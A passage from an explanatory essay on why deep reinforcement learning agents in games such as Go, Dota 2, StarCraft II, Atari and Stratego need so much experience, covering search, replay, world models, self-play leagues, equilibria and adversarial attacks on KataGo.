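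The other proposed cause is weak inductive bias, meaning that the network starts with few assumptions about what it is going to learn. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a situation, and some rule based on them determines whether it is dangerous. A learner that assumes nothing about the rule has to see all 1,024 combinations. A learner that assumes the rule depends on a single feature has only 20 possible rules to choose from, two for each feature, and five well-chosen examples can be enough. But if the true rule involves two features, this learner will never find it. Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. A network that can learn Go, StarCraft or Dota with few changes has to allow for a very wide range of rules, so it needs more data.

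OpenAI tried taking more learning steps on the same data in Dota 2. This should have worked if small steps were the only problem, but it failed. With so few assumptions to constrain it, the network can fit a small set of games in ways that don't hold for the next ones. The small steps and the shortage of assumptions therefore make each other worse.

Botvinick and colleagues also argue that slow learning can make fast learning possible later. An agent can store individual events and use them when it meets a similar situation, which avoids learning in small steps, but it must first slowly learn which situations are similar. It can also acquire better assumptions by training on many related tasks, which is called meta-learning. Most progress on sample efficiency in games, though, has come from learning more from each step of play.

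### Search as a teacher

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) applied to chess, shogi and Go, both trained their networks towards the move probabilities that their tree search produced. Each simulation in this search follows a line of moves from the current position, preferring moves that have looked good so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the line. After AlphaZero's 800 simulations, the best move has usually received the most visits, and each move's share of the visits becomes its target probability. Plaat explains that older chess programs tried to examine every move in case a harmless-looking one hid an attack, whereas this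 kind of search samples moves and deliberately leaves some out.

In an invented example, the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but B is slightly better, leading to a win in 52% of games, compared with 48% for A. With the step size of 0.01 used earlier for AlphaGo, a policy gradient based on wins and losses raises B's probability by an average of 0.009 percentage points per game, though individual games often lower it. If a search instead gives B 600 of its 800 visits, the same step size raises B's probability by 0.17 percentage points, about 18 times as much, whatever the result of the game. One game of Go provides about 150 such search results to learn from.

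KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, got more information from each game. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu trained the network to predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board at the end, as well as who would win. If a player lost because one group of stones died in a corner, the ownership map would show where the stones were lost, which the result alone would not. KataGo also ran a full search on only a fraction of its moves and a quick one on the rest, so it could finish more games with the same amount of computation. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), it surpassed ELF OpenGo, a strong program that had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks.

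Wu estimates that KataGo reduced the computation needed by a factor of 50, but it still played about 4.2 million games. That is not much below AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million and more than 80 times the estimated total for Lee Sedol's lifetime.

Tree search also needs a way to try out moves without playing them. In Go, a few lines of code can do this exactly. This is harder in Dota 2, where the rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines and most of the map is hidden. Ten heroes also act at once, several times a second, and each has thousands of options each time.

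### Replay

DQN, the Atari agent, could reuse old games because it learned something different from a policy gradient. It estimated the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and trained that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward $r$ that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. The target doesn't depend on what the agent did next, so a step recorded by a bad player is still useful. Suppose the agent once picked up a key and saw no point in it. Weeks later it learns that keys open a treasure room. It can then take the old record out of its memory, called a replay buffer, and raise the value of picking up the key without having to go back for it.

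The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per environment step. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, give it as 0.25 for DQN and 8 for the best version of BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 agent. With batches of 32, DQN therefore used each recorded step about 8 times and BBF about 256 times, whereas OpenAI Five was designed to use each step once.

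BBF takes several precautions to avoid the collapse that OpenAI saw. It regularly resets part of the network so that early mistakes don't become fixed, and it shrinks the weights a little at each update. It also learns to predict its own internal description of future situations, which gives it something to learn from even when there is no reward. Its performance is still fragile. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's network about five times larger without further precautions, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72, where 1 is the human level. When they used the extra capacity for five separate networks and averaged their estimates, the score rose to 0.96. But the averaged version beat the original in only 15 of 26 games, and it needed eight times as many GPU-hours.

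### Planning in a learned model

An agent can also learn to predict the game and then practise on its own predictions. MuZero, by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), runs AlphaZero's search without being given the rules. One network turns the screen or board into an internal state. A second takes that state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third estimates the value and the move probabilities from any internal state. The search looks ahead by applying the second network repeatedly. MuZero predicts only the quantities the search needs, not what the screen will look like. It matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi.

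EfficientZero (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero to learn from small amounts of data. Its main addition was to compare each internal state the model predicted with the one computed from the screen that actually followed. The model therefore learns from every step of play, even when there is no reward.

The Dreamer agents train their policy on short sequences imagined by a world model, without a search tree. They learn this model from recorded play, and it predicts how a compressed version of the scene will develop. Danijar Hafner, who led the work, told Scientific American that this ability to imagine future scenarios was the key to Dreamer's success. The third version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples.

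Such a model is useful only where it is accurate. A policy trained on the model's predictions can learn to exploit errors in them, and these errors build up as the model predicts further ahead.

### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is the standard test of these ideas. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. It acts on every fourth frame, so those steps cover 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. DQN had 500 times as much. Researchers scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and the professional games tester from the DQN experiments gets 1. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, so an agent that scores 1 has matched a person after about the same amount of practice.

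By this measure, the gap has closed on average. EfficientZero had a mean score of 1.94 in 2021, and its second version reached about 2.4 in 2024. BBF's mean is about 2.2. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 1.25 for the third version of Dreamer, and between 0.5 and 1 for several agents that don't plan.

A few easy games greatly raise these mean scores. The table combines Dreamer's scores from *NASDAQ* with the reference scores from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

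| Game | Random play | Human tester | Dreamer, third version | Share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 683 | 89% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 398 | 52% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,118 | 13% |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 97 | 5% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

In Freeway the player scores only by getting a chicken across a road, so an agent that never gets across gets no points to learn from. To limit the effect of games like Boxing, many researchers drop the highest and lowest quarter of the results before averaging. BBF then scores 1.05 and EfficientZero 1.02, so a typical result is about the same as the tester's.

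Even so, these agents learned from scratch in two hours what took DQN hundreds of hours, so deep RL does not necessarily need thousands of times more practice than a person.

### Longer games

Craftax, an open-ended survival game for testing RL agents, is a useful intermediate case between Atari and Dota 2. The player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and descends through a dungeon that is different in every game. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) wrote Craftax to run extremely fast. On the simpler version, Craftax-Classic, PPO trains for a billion steps in under an hour on one GPU and averages 90% of the maximum reward.

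In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), an agent with a learned model of the game reached about 70% on Craftax-Classic after only a million steps. An earlier version of the paper puts a human expert at 65% and DreamerV3 at 53%. PPO used a thousand times as much experience as the agent with the learned model and ended with a higher score. Saving experience may not be worthwhile in a game that takes so little compute to run, but even far more experience doesn't fix everything. The PPO agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) still found a diamond in only 35% of its games after 10 billion steps.

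The full version of Craftax is much harder. It has 67 achievements, and a game can last 100,000 steps. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes an agent that learned the game from scratch with PPO over 20 billion steps and earned 71% of the maximum reward. It makes armour, casts fireballs and fights down to the sixth level of the dungeon.

Cornelisse also examined why the game is hard to explore by letting an untrained network play 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps each. By chance, it completed simple achievements like making a wooden pickaxe, and it entered the dungeon in about 4 of the 1,000 games. It never reached 53 of the 67 achievements. An agent can only reach these in stages, by first learning skills that make it likely enough to reach the next achievement by chance.

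*The Craftax Benchmark* reports that one of the game's makers took about five hours to complete every achievement in a single game. Even at ten key presses a second, that is 180,000 steps. Cornelisse's agent took more than 100,000 times as many without reaching the end. The comparison is unfair to the agent, because this player already knew the game's workings extremely well. But it suggests that the large gap between agents and people seen in Dota 2 reappears in long games whose rewards are hard to find, even without an opponent.

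Some researchers give agents more experience instead of reducing how much they need. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) study agents that stop improving for reasons other than poor exploration or too small a network. Their remedy is to run a million copies of the game at once.

### Why Atari doesn't settle the matter for Dota 2 and StarCraft II

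The 26 games in Atari 100k need little memory and no advanced exploration. Most show the whole situation on the screen and add to the score every few seconds, and the player has at most 18 actions. Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide most of the map, offer thousands of actions or more, and determine the winner only at the end. Two hours of Dota 2 would give an agent two or three results, one per game.

The human standard is also different, since matching a tester after two hours of practice is easier than beating professionals who have played for years. How efficiently an agent learns at the start may be a poor guide to how efficiently it learns near the top, where Rerun's last improvements took most of its practice.

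No one has shown that the remedies work in games like Dota 2. Heavy reuse of data works for BBF, with many precautions, and failed for OpenAI's agent, but the two agents differ in too many ways for us to predict from either result how a Dota agent built like BBF would perform. A learned model would have to predict hidden units and their movements. It would also have to predict the other players, and in self-play the opponent changes every time the agent learns something.

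## What self-play supplies and what it costs

Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 all need an opponent. People could not have played the thousands of years of games on which the agents trained, and a hand-written program plays at one fixed level. In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself. The method goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program from IBM. Self-play also affects how much experience an agent needs.

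### An opponent of the right strength

A beginner agent that plays only professionals loses every game. If the only reward is for winning, the value function soon learns to predict the loss, every advantage shrinks to about zero and the policy stops improving. An agent that wins every game has the same problem. Results carry the most information when they are hardest to predict. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and an agent wins a fraction $x$ of its games, the variance of the result is $x(1-x)$. That is 0.25 when the sides are equal and about 0.01 when the agent wins 99% of the time.

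An agent playing against its own latest copy wins half its games at every stage of training. At first both sides act at random, so playing slightly better can be enough to win. As the agent improves, so does its opponent, and mistakes that once went unpunished start to lose games. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum because the task gets harder at the agent's pace without anyone designing the lessons.

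In a symmetric game, one network can play both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the second player's policy as $\pi_j(\cdot \mid s) = \pi_i(\cdot \mid \psi(s))$, where $\psi$ converts the state $s$ to the other player's point of view. The agent can then learn from both sides of every game using ordinary single-agent methods such as PPO.

### Going round in circles

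An agent that learns to beat its latest version has made progress only if it can also beat the older ones. A game is transitive if, whenever strategy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain that self-play produces ever stronger agents when a game is roughly transitive, but can cycle through strategies without overall improvement when it isn't.

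Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of self-play that cycles without improving. If version 1 of an agent always plays rock and each new version is the best reply to the one before, version 2 plays paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. A developer who watched only each version's win rate against its predecessor would see constant success, even though version 301 plays rock just as version 1 did.

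Fictitious self-play avoids this by training each new version against all previous versions equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second learns to play paper. The third also plays paper, which beats rock and ties with itself. Scissors then does as well as paper against the first three versions. If each tie is settled by switching moves, the next three versions play scissors, the three after that play rock, then three play paper, and so on. After 300 versions, each move is played by a third of them, to within one percentage point.

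Each version still plays a single move, though, so anyone who knew that move could beat it every time. Only the average of all the versions, which picks one at random for each game, has become hard to beat.

Training against past opponents also helps prevent forgetting. In rock-paper-scissors no single move beats everything, but a StarCraft or Dota player can scout the opponent and adapt, so one policy can learn counters to many strategies. A network tends to forget the counters it stops practising. DeepMind describes agents that keep improving against themselves while forgetting how to beat their earlier versions.

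### OpenAI Five's past opponents

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Berner and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every ten iterations and gave each copy a quality score $q_i$. The chance of meeting copy $i$ in a game against a past version was

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. If a past copy won, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

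$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past copies and $\eta$ is 0.01.

The division by $p_i$ corrects for how often the agent meets each copy. A copy that it meets ten times as often loses a tenth as much of its score each time the agent beats it, so on average every score falls in proportion to the agent's current win rate against that copy. Over time, the agent meets fewer of the copies that are easy to beat and more of the difficult ones. No score ever rises, but the chances depend only on differences between scores, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old copy, that copy becomes a more frequent opponent as the other scores fall. Early in training, when the agent improved quickly, old copies soon became useless. Later the agent met a much wider range of them.

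Playing 20% of games against past versions would not be enough to stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. If the latest version plays rock and the pool of past versions is evenly balanced, the agent faces rock in about 87% of its games, and paper is still the best reply. In Dota, the games against past versions probably did more to prevent forgetting than to stop cycles. The team said it aimed to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and loses the rest.

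### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II's unit types counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors, and DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. It solved this with league training, in which some agents are trained to find the others' weaknesses. The league had twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three races. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of these agents to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

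The three main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to be good at the game. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league. The other 15% were against past exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, those games were ordinary self-play.

Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league. The exploiter was then reset to the network that imitated human play and looked for another weakness. The six league exploiters searched in the same way for strategies that nobody in the league could beat, but had only a one in four chance of being reset each time a copy was frozen. Neither kind of exploiter had to be good in general. DeepMind compares them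 to a friend who helps a player train by practising one strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues also changed how agents choose past opponents, because playing all of them equally wastes games on players that the agent almost always beats. In prioritised fictitious self-play, agent $A$ meets opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

The usual choice was $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the opponents that are hardest to beat. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead used $f(x) = x(1-x)$, the variance of the result, which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows an invented pool of three opponents, with $p = 2$.

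| Agent's win rate against the opponent | 95% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of games, equal choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of games, $(1-x)^2$ | 0.3% | 28% | 72% |
| Share of games, $x(1-x)$ | 10% | 55% | 35% |

The league still needed human games to explore different strategies. An agent used to ground units loses when it first tries aircraft, so it stops using them, much as OpenAI's heroes learned to avoid Roshan. AlphaStar started from a network that imitated people and was penalised for departing from that network's choices. In many games, the main agents also earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human game. Each strategy was recorded as a list of the first 20 buildings and units and a summary of everything built later. When AlphaStar played people, it chose its own strategy.

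### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and ten billion steps, or about 117 years of play. On their rating scale, a player that never acts scores 0, a very easy built-in opponent scores 418 and the built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
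| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, so most of the agent's strength came from playing against its latest version. But at a typical moment in training, it beat some earlier version only 46% of the time. Mixing in past opponents largely prevented this forgetting, with almost no loss of strength.

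Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The effect on the whole population was larger. The team also measured how well one league does against another when each uses its best mixture of players. The score was 6% with main agents only, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Some of the gain may come from having more agents in training.

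In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles, about 2.5% of all possible sets of three players. In each cycle, every player beats the next at least 70% of the time. Nearly all the cycles involved an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. So cycles are common in StarCraft II, but newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The main agents also improved steadily against 17 strategies kept out of the league.

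Human data mattered most. An agent that learned without it reached a rating of 149, well below the very easy built-in opponent. Imitation alone reached 936. Adding self-play after imitation raised the rating by only 84 points, to 1,020. A penalty for departing from human choices raised it to 1,400, and rewards for following human strategies brought it to 1,540. Starting from human play was therefore not enough, because an agent in unconstrained self-play soon lost much of what it had learned from people. We can't tell from this test whether the agent without human data would have caught up with far more practice.

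Later teams have tried to make league training more effective or do it with less compute. *TStarBot-X* (2020) had to train its league while consuming data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and generating it at about a seventy-third. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives exploiters specific goals, which makes them much better at finding weaknesses, and trains agents to model what their opponent is doing.

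### What an equilibrium guarantees

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, but it may not exploit bad play. For example, someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against anyone, even an opponent who always plays rock and would lose every time to paper.

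*Reinforcement Learning* reports that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, such as Go. In these games, the best move in a position depends only on what can happen next. When information is hidden, it also depends on what the player would have done with other cards or units. A bluff, for example, works only if the player holds the strong hand it imitates often enough. Changing one decision therefore alters the value of others, and simple self-play can cycle through strategies indefinitely. Fictitious self-play still converges in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information if each new version is a true best reply and the player uses the average of all versions.

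Deep RL agents do not meet these conditions exactly. Their networks learn approximate replies from a limited number of games, and OpenAI Five played its latest policy instead of an average of its policies. Even in Go, a proof that assumes exact learning doesn't cover positions the network has rarely seen, so an unusual opponent can still find weaknesses.

With three or more players, an equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose three people each choose red or blue, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays 1 to each of the others. If everyone chooses red, nobody gains by switching alone. But if two of them switch to blue together, the third loses 2, despite playing an equilibrium strategy.

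Teammates have a different problem. If two of them succeed whenever they choose the same gate out of two, "both left" and "both right" are equally good equilibria. Two self-play runs can settle on different gates, and an agent from one run may fail with a partner from the other.

Population methods can still reach a form of equilibrium in such games. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) reports that its agents converged to a coarse correlated equilibrium in every game tested. This is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. It requires a joint plan for all the players that none of them expects to gain by deciding beforehand to ignore, if the others follow it. It therefore guarantees nothing to a player who meets people with no such plan.

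Dota 2 lies in between. The two teams have opposite interests, and one network controls all five heroes on a side, so a match resembles a two-player game. But rewards for gold or experience would have broken the zero-sum structure, because both teams could have profited by collecting gold without fighting. Berner and colleagues restored it by subtracting the enemy team's reward from the agent's own. Any guarantee would then cover only the team as a whole, and would apply to the shaped rewards rather than to winning.

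### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego, tackled cycling by changing the learning rule. In Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes pools of past opponents, shaped rewards and expert data as "helpful tricks" that lack a theoretical foundation and are hard to tune.

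They explain their alternative with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium is 50% heads for both. But when one player leans towards heads, the other gains by adapting, which makes the first player adapt in turn, and ordinary learning circles around the equilibrium without getting closer. DeepNash's method changes each player's reward to

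$$r - \eta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)} + \eta \log \frac{\pi'(a')}{\pi'_{\text{reg}}(a')}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two players' policies, $a$ and $a'$ are their actions, and the policies marked "reg" are fixed reference policies. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when its opponent does the same relative to the opponent's own reference policy. This dampens the circling, and the policies settle at one point. They then become the new reference policies, and the process repeats.

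In the team's example, $\eta$ is 0.2 and both references start at 99.9% heads. Learning first settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Repeating the calculation gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. The team can prove that the sequence reaches the equilibrium for simple games like this. In Stratego, a network only approximates each step, and nobody can measure how far the result is from equilibrium because that would require computing the best possible reply to it.

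DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and placed third in the site's rankings. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

### Ataraxos

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, was one of the players who beat DeepNash. He later lost a 20-game series to another self-play program, Ataraxos, winning once and drawing four times. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that he was told the program would not adapt to his play, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. Twenty games against one player are a small sample, but the series was a much harder test of a fixed strategy than anonymous online games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world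 championship.

Ataraxos learned from scratch, without human games. Like DeepNash, it learned with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but it coordinated the strength of that penalty with the size of its learning steps. Both started large and shrank during training. When the team relaxed the penalty too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then it learned slowly and became predictable and often easy to exploit.

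The agent also trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and reduced the amount of play needed. Before each move in a real game, a second network predicted the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program played out candidate moves against those predictions.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Ratio |
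|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34 |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion | 100–200 |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 | about 375–560 |

Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's cost, relying partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took. On these figures, a dollar paid for between 1,200 and 1,800 games for DeepNash and about 20,000 for Ataraxos. Ataraxos cost less because it played 34 times fewer games and each game was 11 to 17 times cheaper.

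Ataraxos still practised far more than any person. Someone who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000 games, and Ataraxos played about 1,100 times as many.

### Cheap games and strange opponents

Self-play makes games so easy to generate that developers have little reason to use fewer. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as reward. After seven days on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator can run more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU. Even Sokota and colleagues, who cared about sample efficiency, weighed it against speed when choosing the size of their network. They would presumably have chosen differently if each game had needed a human opponent.

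The agent also spends much of its practice against opponents that play unlike any person. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve learning agents were exploiters, so about three-quarters of the league's practice went to players that DeepMind never intended to use against people. At one stage, OpenAI's heroes tended to move as a group of five and fight whoever they met, giving up the resources elsewhere on the map. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to different parts of the map, but a later test found little benefit.

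An experiment with Ataraxos shows how knowledge of these opponents can mislead. The program's search normally stays close to the moves its network is most likely to play. When Sokota and colleagues removed that restriction, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 the network achieved without search. The search had found moves that worked against the network itself but not against other opponents.

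But strange opponents can teach an agent things that people don't know. Stratego players noticed that Ataraxos often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and that it tried some bluffs they consider far too risky. Practice against human-like opponents might have discouraged both.

Self-play can't be the whole reason agents need so much experience, since DQN needed hundreds of hours to learn Atari games that have no second player learning alongside it. Ataraxos suggests that better learning rules can greatly reduce the training that self-play requires. But its developers had an exact, very fast simulator and a two-player zero-sum game, in which a strategy can be safe against every opponent.

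## What happens when maps, rules or opponents change

Five days after OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI let anyone play against it in OpenAI Five Arena, an event that ran from 18 to 21 April 2019. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could beat it reliably, which a single win over a famous team couldn't show. Irpan (2019) recalls in a blog post that this had already happened to an earlier OpenAI bot, which played Dota one against one. It beat several professionals, then lost to many different odd strategies when the public got to play it.

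### New opponents in Dota 2

The agent's 99.4% win rate counts abandoned games as wins, and these make up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. People often left when they were losing, and some left straight after choosing heroes. Excluding abandoned games barely changes the win rate, which becomes 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses).

Only 29 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, and one of them won ten games. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, but this overstates their strength because the group excludes teams that never won.

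The team with ten wins used the same strategy throughout, according to the news site ONE Esports. Its players spread out across the map and avoided group fights with the agent's heroes. They intercepted the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are near. They also turned invisible, attacked buildings and ran away. The agent handled invisibility badly and was slow to defend its main structure, so the players bought items that damage buildings and destroyed that structure quickly once they could reach it.

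Copies of the agent probably rarely played like this in training. Berner and colleagues say that early versions favoured large group fights and fell far behind when the other team avoided them. The final agent was more flexible, but apparently not enough to handle opponents who spent a whole game refusing to fight.

OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so a team that found a weakness could use it again. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that works against hand-written bots. But players spent only two and a half hours on average with the agent, and most had hardly begun to look for one. After the champions lost 2–0, their player N0tail guessed that they would win at least one game out of five and would start winning "very very reliably" over 50 games, but nobody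 tested this.

### Beating a Go program without playing well

Researchers have searched Go programs for weaknesses much more thoroughly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download.

Such a network is called an adversary. It starts from random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could feed any position into that network and read the output, but had no access to the weights. The adversary first plays early, weak versions of KataGo. As it starts to win, it moves on to later versions, and then to the latest version, which is given more and more search.

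The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go put the adversary ahead, which is arguably a technicality. After the team added a rule about when KataGo may pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and the second adversary wins by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

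KataGo is much stronger than the best people when it runs 4,096 simulations per move, but the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a very good home computer.

Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which in turn beats any amateur or professional who plays normally. Self-play researchers might have hoped that such cycles would disappear at high levels of skill.

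Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other Go programs.

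The adversary trained against KataGo for about 2,200 GPU-days, using 14% of the computation that went into KataGo itself. No one has ever studied a human player that intensively, and a similar search might find a weakness in any player. But people can easily teach a novice to defend against this attack, and a person who had lost a ring of stones to it would presumably watch for it in the next game. KataGo had not learned the defence despite having played vastly more Go than any human.

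### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

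In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table gives each program's results against ring attacks from an adversary trained to beat it.

| Program | Defence | Simulations per move | Games won by the adversary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
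| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | more of the same | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, retrained by the team | nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
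| A new program | a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In each of the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it practised against and could still beat the earlier ones, but it lost to the next. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person would find these differences slight and the attack no harder to stop, but KataGo had to learn each variant almost as if it were new.

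KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it processes the board in small neighbouring patches and combines the results. KataGo's developer suspected that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it before.

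Self-play is therefore a likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't prove it. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will attack it, so their games won't expose the error. AlphaStar's league exploiters were trained to find such errors, and both teams suggest that similar methods might produce a more robust Go program, though neither tried one.

Another attack exploits a rule in most versions of Go that forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a spot where it then needs to take one back, and this rule forbids the recapture. One input to KataGo's network marks the moves that the rule forbids, so the agent had the information but had not learned to use it here. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper search.

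The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but the strongest network they tested, from May 2024, was not.

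### New levels

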